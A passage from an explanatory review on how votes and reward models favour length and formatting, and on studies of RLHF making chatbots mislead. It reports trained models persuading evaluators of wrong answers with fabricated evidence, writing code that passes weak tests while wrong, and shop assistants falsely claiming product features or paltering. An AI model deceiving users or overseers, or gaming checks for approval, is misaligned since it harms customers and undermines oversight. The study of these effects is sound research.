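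| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 | Chance of beating an equal rival with one unit more of the feature (from the 2025 coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 50.3% |

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, describe the unit as a standardized relative difference, so one unit is one standard deviation of the ratio in the formula above, across all battles, not a fixed number of words. An answer twice as long as its rival has a ratio of 1/3, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 58% if the standard deviation were 0.25, or to about 54% if it were 0.5.

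One standard deviation of extra length gives an answer a modest advantage in a single battle, but that advantage is large compared with the differences between models. It equals about a third of the 0.75 gap between GPT-4-turbo and its predecessor GPT-4-0613 in early 2024. Headers, lists and bold text together add about 0.06 on the same scale, which would raise the chance of winning an even battle from 50% to less than 52%.

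Emoji had a coefficient of almost zero (−0.0039). Tone mattered a little more, with coefficients of 0.0285 for very positive answers and −0.0428 for negative ones. The raw win rates show larger differences, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But those rates also reflect other advantages of the very positive answers, including the models that wrote them. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute to users who asked for an insult, as in "Roast me", where a rude answer is better.

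With tone and emoji in the formula, Claude 3.7 rose noticeably, while Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. According to Arena, Meta had customized that Llama model for human preference. Its fall fits that description, since a model adjusted to win votes would be expected to produce more of whatever wins them, but this is thin evidence. The regression indicates that part of the model's rank was associated with measurable style, but not how Meta produced that style or whether the answers also got better. Grok-3 also fell, and there was no similar statement about it.

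### Other arenas, other controls

*SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard that Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI developers, runs inside its own chat application. As people use the application normally, it occasionally offers them a second answer, from another model, to compare with the one they would have received anyway. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of these comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the side of the screen made no difference, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. Two thousand tokens is a very large difference, roughly 1,500 English words.

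Scale controlled for length, formatting and loading time. It included loading time because both answers appear on the screen as the models write them. With all the controls applied, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for formatting alone.

Users tended to favour the answer that took longer to load. Scale suggests that they may subconsciously take the delay as a sign of deeper thought, which would be an effect on the reader. But it also acknowledges that differences it didn't measure could explain the pattern. For example, a model may spend longer on a question that needs more work and give a better answer because of it. As with length, this makes it hard to tell whether the votes reflect the content or an effect on the reader.

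The most thorough analysis of this kind is by Zilinskas and colleagues, who used 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner from compar:IA, the French government's arena. They reconstructed the text each voter had seen when voting, because about 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. Their regression included formatting, length and several measures of language, along with the scores of 116 models. They report each result as the change in an answer's odds of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation. A 19% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to about 54%.

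| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes. The length figure isn't comparable with Arena's coefficient, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the raw difference in tokens instead of the relative one. Most estimates shrink as other features are added to the regression, and the one for lists falls nearly to zero. Because the features occur together, a regression on votes alone can't determine how much each contributes.

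Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety of vocabulary as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens. It is nearly unrelated to length and had the largest positive coefficient of all. Unlike bold text, it isn't visible at a glance, so its influence suggests that voters do read. Results from short and long conversations also suggest this. In the full regression, bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when users voted after a single exchange and by only 3.1% when they voted after several, while the figure for vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that bold text is a cue that counts for less once a reader has other evidence. They go no further because users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

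Adjusting for everything moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Formatting and length also affect rankings on compar:IA's public leaderboard, which applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Why longer answers might deserve their votes

A sceptic could argue that votes measure an answer's effect on the reader rather than its quality, because longer answers win more often than shorter ones even though padding an answer doesn't make it better.

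Four separate collections of votes and ratings give strong evidence that longer answers tend to win votes, but this doesn't show that voters are rewarding length instead of quality. Padding is worthless, but chatbots don't usually lengthen answers by padding them at random. If longer answers tend to contain something that readers rightly value, a voter who ignored length would still choose them more often than not. Longer answers may hold more information, better models may write at greater length, and readers may simply want detail.

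Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, argue for the information explanation. In the 14 public preference datasets they examined, chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones. They propose that the quality people perceive in an answer has two parts. One is desirability, which includes correctness, consistency and the absence of insults, and doesn't depend on length. The other is "information mass", which grows with length.

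To test this, they had GPT-4 write answers under different instructions and compared each version with its ordinary answer, which scores 50% by construction. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But when they pasted the same answer three times, tripling the length without adding information, it lost more often than it won. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad and unrelated details were about as long as the ordinary ones and also lost.

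So length without content didn't win. But the judge in these experiments was GPT-4, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 generally favours length and formatting more strongly than human voters do. It rejected empty repetition despite this preference, which is reassuring, but a hurried reader may be easier to fool than a program that processes every word. Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is, given the question. A fluent false sentence can be as unpredictable as a true one, so an answer can have a large information mass and still be wrong. Hu and colleagues sensibly put correctness under desirability, so their explanation for why long answers win doesn't imply that the additional information is accurate.

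The idea that better models write more can explain only part of the pattern. On compar:IA, models that used more formatting had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60), and the estimate for bold text fell from +29.1% to +11.0% when the regression accounted for which model wrote the answer. The remaining +11.0% needs another explanation, as does the part of the length pattern on Arena that remained after the same adjustment.

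A stricter check is to compare two answers from the same model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) made this comparison in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people put questions to several models at once and rated each answer from 1 to 100. Of the 12 features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in the same conversation received 5.6 more points, after allowing for the model and the answer's position on the screen. Relevance to the question was associated with 3.7 more points, and lists and headings with 1.9. In later turns, participants rated two answers from one model, and length was still associated with 1.8 more points. Differences between models cannot explain this result, but other differences between the two answers, such as completeness, could.

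### Readers who asked for brevity

PRISM participants could also comment after each conversation, which gives more direct evidence on whether readers reward length because they want detail. Chen, Zheng and Zhu wrote rules to detect requests for longer or shorter answers in these comments. They found at least one request for longer answers from 24% of participants and at least one for shorter answers from 7%. An independent coder's check suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of all such requests, and that roughly three quarters of those they flagged were genuine.

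Even with such a crude measure, people who asked for brevity rewarded length less. The researchers gave each participant a net score, the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. The average weight on length was 5.6 points, and it was 0.78 points lower for a participant one standard deviation higher on this score. The relationship held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so the comments weren't just explanations of the ratings. For somebody who asked for brevity every time, the weight would be 6.2 points lower, about enough to cancel the average reward for length, but this is an extrapolation because hardly anyone in the sample came close to doing so.

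By contrast, how participants ranked the qualities they wanted in an AI system did not predict how much they rewarded length. Before the first conversation, they had rated the importance of its being factual, creative, safe and so on.

The reward for length depends partly on preferences that people can state, and an answer that meets such a preference is better for that reader. These results count against the view that length simply sways readers. If it did, people who had asked for shorter answers would reward length as much as anyone else. The association is small, though, and requests that participants wrote in a conversation just after rating its answers showed no detectable relationship with the weight they gave length there. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also found that participants differed consistently in their taste for length. In units of each person's own spread of ratings, the average weight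 was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about one participant in eleven would prefer shorter answers.

Even if a reader votes for the longer answer because she wants detail, her vote may not be a good guide to the truth. PRISM participants also rated the answers they had chosen, and they rated longer ones as more factual and informative. These ratings had almost no relationship with the density of numbers and names, which the researchers had intended as a measure of factual content. PRISM didn't check the facts, so the longer answers may really have been more informative. But the ratings do show how length could lead to a sincere mistake. If a reader takes length as a sign of thoroughness, her vote is both an assessment of the answer and an effect of its length. Whether the vote is correct depends on how closely length matches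 substance in the answers she sees.

### Do adjusted rankings agree better with outside tests?

If style were mainly a distraction from quality, removing its influence should bring a ranking closer to measures of ability that don't use votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the compar:IA ranking with several such measures. One version was unadjusted, one was adjusted for formatting, and one was adjusted for formatting, length and language. The broadest measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI's summary of models' results on many tests. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

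| Outside measure | Models in common | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

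Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven usable measures, including three not shown here. Adjusting for everything lowered it on six and raised it only on the programming test. If the sceptic's argument were right, these adjustments should have raised the correlations. The results fit the idea that better models write fuller and more organized answers, so controlling for length and formatting removes some evidence of ability along with any bias.

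The result isn't conclusive. The confidence interval for every difference between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings included zero, and with so few shared models, a real improvement would be hard to detect. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved most on the public leaderboard, aren't in the Epoch comparison. Math and science tests also measure something narrower than the quality of an everyday answer. Still, calling the adjusted ranking the true one requires evidence that it tracks quality better, and the best attempt to find that evidence has failed. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, because the difference between them indicates how much a model's position depends on presentation.

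### The same words, read and heard

Unlike these studies, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) kept the words of each answer fixed while changing its presentation. Some participants read the answers, and others heard them in a synthetic voice. The study used 100 questions from PRISM, with two answers each. Participants in the United States rated the answers from 1 to 100, and 94 of them passed the attention check. Each answer received about nine ratings in each form.

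Ratings rose with answer length in both groups, by 4.9 points per standard deviation among readers and 3.5 among listeners. The 1.4-point difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), but this comparison can test the information explanation in a way the other studies can't. Both groups received exactly the same words, so the difference must come from how people took the answers in, not from what the longer answers contained. Information may still explain most of the other 3.5 points.

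The experiment shows that the medium changes how much people reward length, but not whether readers or listeners judged the answers correctly. Readers may give length too much credit, because they can see at a glance which answer is longer, take that as a sign of effort, and skim the parts they don't need. Listeners had no such quick sign and had to hear each answer in full the first time. A longer answer may also be less useful when heard, because a spoken list of twelve items is slow and hard to remember.

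When Broukhim and colleagues averaged the ratings in each group, readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 questions, about the rate expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is noise, since agreement rose when they counted only questions on which the groups had clearer preferences. Neither medium favoured one kind of answer overall. The preferred answer changed for 68% of the questions that made sense only in the light of the previous exchange, against 35% of the others. In their comments, readers mentioned "detail" more often, and listeners mentioned "user" and "help" more often.

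The same content often won in only one of the two forms, written or spoken. If votes were assessments of content in the simplest sense, it would have won in both. A defender of votes could reasonably reply that people were judging answers for two different uses, but then a vote does not measure a quality of the words alone. Developers who convert written answers into speech and keep the written votes as training data may also be rewarding answers that people would not choose if they heard them.

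### What reward models do with formatting

Reward models learn from votes, which don't record why length or formatting went with winning. Hu and colleagues used ten widely used reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed versions of GPT-4's answers. All ten scored the detailed version highest and the concise one lowest. The average scores were 4.1 for detailed, 3.2 for ordinary and 1.2 for concise. The detailed versions may have deserved a higher score, so this result alone doesn't show a fault in the models.

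Zhang and colleagues tested how few examples it takes to teach a reward model to prefer certain formatting. From a dataset that GPT-4 had judged, they removed every pair in which an answer contained one of the patterns they were studying, such as bold text or a list, which left 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on the rest still preferred the answer with bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added artificial pairs in which the answer with bold text always won. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, but they raised the preference for bold to 88%. The same share of artificial pairs favoring lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Real votes are far less one-sided, so the experiment exaggerates the danger, but it shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference from a few hundred consistent examples.

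Zhang and colleagues next used the reward models to improve a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In the mildest method, the chatbot wrote many answers to each question and they kept the one with the highest score. With a reward model that had learned to favor both patterns, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew to 256. Training the chatbot directly on pairs ranked by the reward model also increased the formatting, even when the reward model had been trained without any artificial pairs. The increase was greatest when they trained the chatbot in rounds, with the reward model scoring its new answers each time.

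Their explanation is that it is usually easier for a model to change its format than to improve its content. This is true whatever the voters' reasons were. Voters may have favoured answers with bold text only because careful answers tended to use it, but a chatbot trained on their votes can just as easily use it in a careless one.

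## Whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Readers who distrust bold text can easily ignore it. A fluent argument for a wrong answer is harder to discount because readers must first find out that the answer is wrong. If hurried readers approve such answers and a developer trains a model on their approval, the training might make answers more persuasive without making them more accurate.

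Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea. They used the term U-Sophistry, with U for "unintended", for a chatbot getting better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although nobody meant to train it to do so. They contrasted this with I-Sophistry, which researchers induce on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive its readers. Most earlier studies had examined I-Sophistry. Wen and colleagues wrote that they had used a standard RLHF pipeline, so their results would apply to ordinary training, but other researchers later disputed this.

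### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the chatbot had to choose one and write an argument for it. The programming task used the APPS problems described earlier. The starting models were Llama 2 for the questions and Deepseek-Coder for the programs, both small models with 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate good examples, then applied reinforcement learning, and compared the models before and after the reinforcement learning.

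For the questions, they trained two chatbots, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on verdicts that people gave, with no time limit, on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was trained on 38,716 Arena comparisons covering all sorts of prompts. For programming, the reward was the stand-in for students' judgement described earlier, which checked code against only the two simplest tests.

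People then judged each version's answers to 250 questions, without knowing which version had written them. For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues hired native English speakers with experience in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial phase, Wen and colleagues kept 35 of the 45, dropping the least accurate, including those who simply agreed with the chatbot. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students.

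The question-answering evaluators had the full passage but only three minutes. A passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they could look things up in it but not read all of it. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a mistaken one. The programming evaluators had ten minutes and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict. Both groups therefore had a financial reason to judge whether an answer was correct, not just whether it was pleasant.

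### Approval of wrong answers

Training led readers to approve the chatbots' answers more often but barely changed how often those answers were correct. The table shows approval gains in percentage points and the other results as counts per 100.

| Reward used in training | Gain in approval | Mistaken verdicts per 100 answers, before and after | Wrong answers approved per 100, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
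| Questions, reward model trained on QuALITY verdicts | +6.0 | 43 → 59 | 41 → 65 |
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 | 41 → 48 | 47 → 70 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31 → 46 | 30 → 48 |

The last column is the false positive rate. To make the rates comparable, Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that both versions had answered wrongly, which is why the two question-answering rows start from different figures. Their sampling left roughly 100 such questions per row, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain increases of 18 to 24 points.

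With the reward model trained on QuALITY verdicts, readers approved 24 more of every 100 wrong answers, but apparently fewer right ones. If about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, as one would expect from guessing between two options, the added approval of wrong answers alone should have raised overall approval by 12 points. Overall approval rose by only 6, so approval of right answers must have fallen by roughly 12 in 100. The same calculation from the mistaken verdicts gives a fall of about 7. Both estimates are rough because the false positive rates cover only some of the questions, but both show a fall. For the chatbot trained on Arena votes, one calculation shows right answers gaining approval and the other shows them losing it.

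After the model was trained, evaluators also said more often that they were 100% sure a wrong answer to a question was correct. On the programs, they more often said they were 75% sure, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and any program might contain a bug. These figures call for some caution, because Wen and colleagues set the payments to discourage people from answering that they were unsure.

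### How the answers misled readers

Both versions of the question-answering chatbot made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One question was what redirecting money to open-access journals could achieve. Both versions defended the same wrong option, the original with general remarks about publishers' costs and the trained one with long quotations full of figures, including an estimate that open-access publishing would add 0.03% to Australia's GDP. Wen and colleagues class this as fabricated evidence. The evaluator agreed with the trained version's answer, citing the "statement and statistics".

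Real quotations could also mislead. The original and trained chatbots were asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a story, were robots or aliens. Both wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story. An evaluator saw that the original chatbot's quotation did not rule out robots. The trained chatbot quoted lines about rule from beyond the stars, and the evaluator concluded that it "provides the evidence needed". Looking up the quotation in the story would not have helped, because the problem was what the chatbot left out.

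The trained chatbot's arguments were also more consistent. The original sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained version kept to its choice, and any mistakes in its reasoning about cause and effect were subtler. Consistency is normally a sign of a good argument, and readers were rewarding a real improvement in the writing, but here it didn't help them tell which option was correct.

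In the programming task, wrong programs from the trained chatbot often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from the original typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained chatbot's program passed the student's tests and the original's failed them, although the trained chatbot's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the original's passed 58.3%. The faulty median function has the same weakness. The result follows fairly directly from the training, which rewarded passing simple tests like the ones the students wrote.

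The programs also became harder to read. Wrong programs from the trained chatbot had more tangled branching and fewer helper functions, the named pieces that programmers divide code into. Students who could not follow the logic relied more on their tests, which the trained chatbot's programs were good at passing. The trained chatbot also made fewer of the mistakes that students look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one problem, where a cinema clerk has to give change, a student spotted that error at once in the original chatbot's program. The trained chatbot's program was also wrong, but it had no obvious flaw and passed all five of the student's tests.

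### Effort, individuals and a different reward

The evidence suggests that lazier reading does not explain the results. On the questions, evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained chatbot's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The results also don't come from a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the reward model trained on QuALITY verdicts, for 76% with the one trained on Arena votes, and for 90% in programming. The programming group had only ten members, and its result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

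As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained chatbots on correctness itself, rewarding the question-answering chatbot only for choosing the right option and the programming chatbot only for passing every test. Evaluators judged the answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, which indicates that the training procedure worked. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the approval-based rewards. On the questions, evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded better arguments. On the programs, their confidence matched the programs' correctness better than before.

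The control is the best evidence that the choice of reward produced the misleading answers, because reinforcement learning by itself did not have the same effect. It also shows that a chatbot that was right more often earned hardly any more approval, so approval can do little to reward accuracy under these reading conditions.

Developers may have trouble spotting the problem. They usually find a bad reward by looking at a few outputs, but the same kind of quick reading had misled the evaluators. Wen and colleagues therefore tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the chatbots in this study, the probe did little better than guessing.

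### What the chatbot and its scorer could not see

Other researchers took the result as evidence about ordinary training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in a reward can cause abrupt changes in behaviour, called it a "powerful, real-world demonstration". Later that year, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the question-answering experiment had a serious flaw.

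They wanted to build on the experiment, so they reran the published code. As in the original experiment, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly for the chatbot trained on Arena votes. But their trained chatbots gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers, A in some runs and B in others, which should not happen if a chatbot reads the passage and answers the question. Even the version from before reinforcement learning chose B 88.5% of the time.

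The cause was in the code, which cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full passages and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer each question. GPT-4o judged that they did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. This check relies on a model's judgment, but GPT-4o had chosen the right option from the full passage in 95% and 92% of cases.

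The reward model could not make up for the missing text, because it saw only the question, two options and an argument, never the passage. In the setting that used QuALITY verdicts, it had also learned from those verdicts without seeing the passages. It could therefore reward an argument only for sounding right. The chatbot usually could not work out the answer, and the reward model could not tell whether it had, so more convincing writing was almost the only way to earn more reward. This accounts well for Wen and colleagues' finding that correctness stayed near 50% on two-option questions while approval rose.

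The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, shortening about a third of them, and limited the chatbot's programs to the same length. The limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why the students found them hard to read. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming.

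### The rerun

They then repaired the setting that used Arena votes and ran it again. Both the chatbot and the reward model now received the whole passage. Llama 2 can handle at most 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They asked the chatbot to reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original had chosen first and explained afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions, telling it to distrust any quotation that did not match the passage word for word.

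This time the reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to 50%. When the chatbot could find the right answer and the scorer could recognise it, training on approval made the chatbot more accurate.

The rerun changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran a further version that kept the new model and instructions but cut and hid the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the passage mattered a great deal. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the newer model or the new instructions must have removed that pattern before the passages were restored. The researchers take this as a sign that the original result is fragile. It also means that a scorer without the passage does not always produce the pattern.

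The rerun covers only one of the three settings, because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days and the researchers had an academic budget. It also included no human evaluators. In the repaired version, 28 of every 100 answers were still wrong, and nobody measured whether readers found them more convincing than the wrong answers from before training, which was the subject of Wen and colleagues' main finding. A chatbot can become more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes become harder to catch.

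### The reply

In a reply included in the challenge, Wen and colleagues wrote that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the study was a "model organism", a simplified system built to study a phenomenon. They had never told the chatbot to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception, or rewarded deception. They defended the shortened passages on the grounds that popular reinforcement learning software commonly cuts text and that many companies lack the computing power for long passages, even if the leading laboratories have it.

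The researchers defended hiding the passage from the reward model as realistic. They argued that people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long passage, so a reward model without it imitates weak human supervision. Earlier experiments on how weak judges can supervise stronger models had also withheld the passage from the judges.

Chandna and colleagues replied to this last argument that judges in the earlier study, which supplied the verdicts, had other aids, such as a debate between two sides and a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Without any of these, a scorer can judge an argument only by how it sounds. They added that the paper had mentioned neither the cuts nor the missing passage, which suggested to them that these were bugs and not choices.

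The reply is right that the deception was unintended, since the chatbot's developers did nothing to encourage it. But the paper also claimed that the training was ordinary. Its abstract speaks of a "standard RLHF pipeline", and a developer who noticed that the model could not answer nearly nine in ten of its training questions would normally fix the data. Limited computing power might lead some developers to cut passages, but that doesn't show that many train on questions that the cuts have made unanswerable. The argument about weak supervision is stronger, because an annotator who rates advice about a contract she has not read is in much the same position as the reward model.

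### Two claims and their support

The original paper made two claims together, and separating them clarifies the dispute. The first is that ordinary RLHF makes chatbots better at misleading people. The second is that training against a scorer that cannot check the answers can raise approval of wrong answers, even among readers who could check them.

The challenge weakens the claim about ordinary RLHF. Of the three experiments behind the claim, the two on question answering trained on largely unanswerable questions, and one of them gave the opposite training result after repair. Nobody has rerun the third, on programming, with full problem descriptions, and its reward was unusually crude because it checked only two of the many tests for each problem. Apart from this experiment, the claim rests on a general argument about incentives. Chandna and colleagues accept that argument and add that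 products trained on their own users' ratings have misled people. But an incentive can have little effect, and in the rerun, which was one realistic case, the incentive to be accurate was stronger.

The claim about scorers that cannot check answers rests on the human evaluations, which the challenge does not undermine. After training with either reward model, the 35 evaluators, who had the full passages, approved 23 or 24 more of every 100 wrong answers. The scorers' lack of those passages counts against the claim about ordinary RLHF, but this claim is about scorers that cannot check. Training on correctness, the control, raised approval of wrong answers much less, which also fits the claim.

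No one has repeated the human part of the study. The chatbots were small and already dated, and the readers had only three minutes, so people with more time or help might have caught more errors. In the rerun with hidden passages, a newer model did not show the same split between reward and accuracy. The human evaluations therefore show that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how often it does.

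The claim matters more in practice the more often scorers can't check what they score. A reward model can't check a summary of a private document it hasn't seen, or an answer whose truth depends on what a product will do after delivery. For a sum or a short program, a competent scorer can often work out the right answer itself.

### A shop assistant that knows the facts

The question-answering experiments do not show what a chatbot does when it has the facts but its scorer does not. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about this case. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true.

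The main experiment is set in an online shop. A chatbot assistant sees a table listing eight features for each of three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature, such as a television with an 8K screen. For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers made three versions of the table, in which the cheapest product had the requested feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. Another language model then read each reply and recorded whether the assistant had claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

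They tested two models before and after RLHF. The table shows how many of every 100 replies claimed that the product had the feature.

| Model | Table says the product has it | Table has no entry | Table says the product lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), before | 87.5 | 20.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3, after | 97.8 | 84.5 | 67.9 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), before | 76.5 | 22.3 | 18.8 |
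| Llama 2, after | 94.5 | 79.1 | 70.9 |

After training, the assistants usually claimed that the product had the feature, whatever the table showed. In the last column, the assistant had the correct information, so missing facts cannot explain its false claims, and Chandna and colleagues' objection that the chatbot had no means of being right does not apply. The model also seemed to retain the information. When the researchers asked it directly whether the product had the feature, training had distorted its answers much less than its replies to customers. They conclude that training made the model "uncommitted" to reporting the truth without confusing it about what was true.

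To measure this, they define a Bullshit Index, which compares the probability $p$ that the model assigns to a statement with its actual claim $y$, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between an assistant's claims and its beliefs. An assistant that asserts exactly what it believes has an index near 0, and so does a systematic liar, because his claims also depend on his beliefs. An assistant whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs has an index near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. This adds less to the results in the table than it may seem to, because an assistant that nearly always says yes makes claims that hardly vary with anything, including its beliefs. The researchers also warn that the probability of a model's one-word answer may not fully capture what it believes.

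In this experiment, a language model supplied the "human" feedback in RLHF. The trained models came from the same group's earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. This simulated customer could not see the table and judged the conversation before learning what it had bought. The experiment therefore fits the claim about scorers that cannot check answers, but it doesn't measure how people vote. The researchers also chose the cheapest product because a customer who gets the desired feature at the lowest price is the most satisfied, which gave the model the strongest incentive to say yes falsely.

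### Misleading without a false statement

The assistants also misled in ways other than making false claims. Liang and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of misleading text in the replies: empty rhetoric, weasel words such as "may help in some cases", unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. In the shop, all four became more common after RLHF. Paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The share of replies that received the top satisfaction rating also rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

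In one example, a customer insisted on a HEPA filter and asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner that had one. Before training, the assistant correctly named a $302 model with the filter. After training, it recommended a $268 model whose filter type the table did not specify. It described this as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", praised its bagless design, and called the $302 model "also a great option" but a bit more expensive. The assistant never said that the cheaper model had the filter, but a customer could easily think it did.

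After RLHF, paltering was also the most harmful of the four to the buyer. The researchers scored each purchase at −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the best price. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of misleading text lowered this score. Before RLHF, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points and unverified claims with a loss of 0.58. Afterwards, the loss from paltering rose to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same at 0.53.

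The counts of misleading text are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because people disagree about what qualifies as paltering or a weasel word. When 1,200 participants labelled 30 replies from another set of scenarios, with ten people judging each reply for each kind of misleading text, their agreement was barely better than chance. The AI judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the participants agreed. In a further study, 300 people who first read the AI judge's reasons agreed with it 89% to 96% of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that the reasons may have swayed them.

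The models had trained on shopping conversations, and the effect was much smaller on other subjects. The four kinds of misleading text rose by about 8% to 10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and by about 4% to 10% on political questions. In the broader scenarios, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o scored 0.952 and 0.987 on the Bullshit Index, close to the maximum. These scores do not show that RLHF was the cause, because there are no pre-RLHF versions of these commercial models to compare them with.

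### When the scorer is another AI

Since AI models now supply many of the judgements that developers train on, it also matters whether an argument can mislead an AI judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) concludes that it can. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini answer questions about images and used 96 wrong and 84 correct answers. Judges saw each answer alone, with an ordinary explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or with a deliberately persuasive argument. Including correct answers lets the researchers check whether a judge has become worse at telling right from wrong or only more lenient. The same distinction matters for the question-answering results of Wen and colleagues, because readers who approve more wrong answers may be approving more answers overall.

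*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined whether AI judges erred more often by approving wrong solutions or by rejecting correct ones. In 14 of 20 experimental conditions, at least 70% of errors were approvals of wrong solutions. These errors are more harmful in training because they reward wrong solutions. Judges that heard an argument from only one side tended to accept a plausible story. Judges that heard no argument tried to work out the answer themselves, and they typically erred by deriving a wrong rule and rejecting a correct answer. One pairing of weaker models made both kinds of mistake about equally often.

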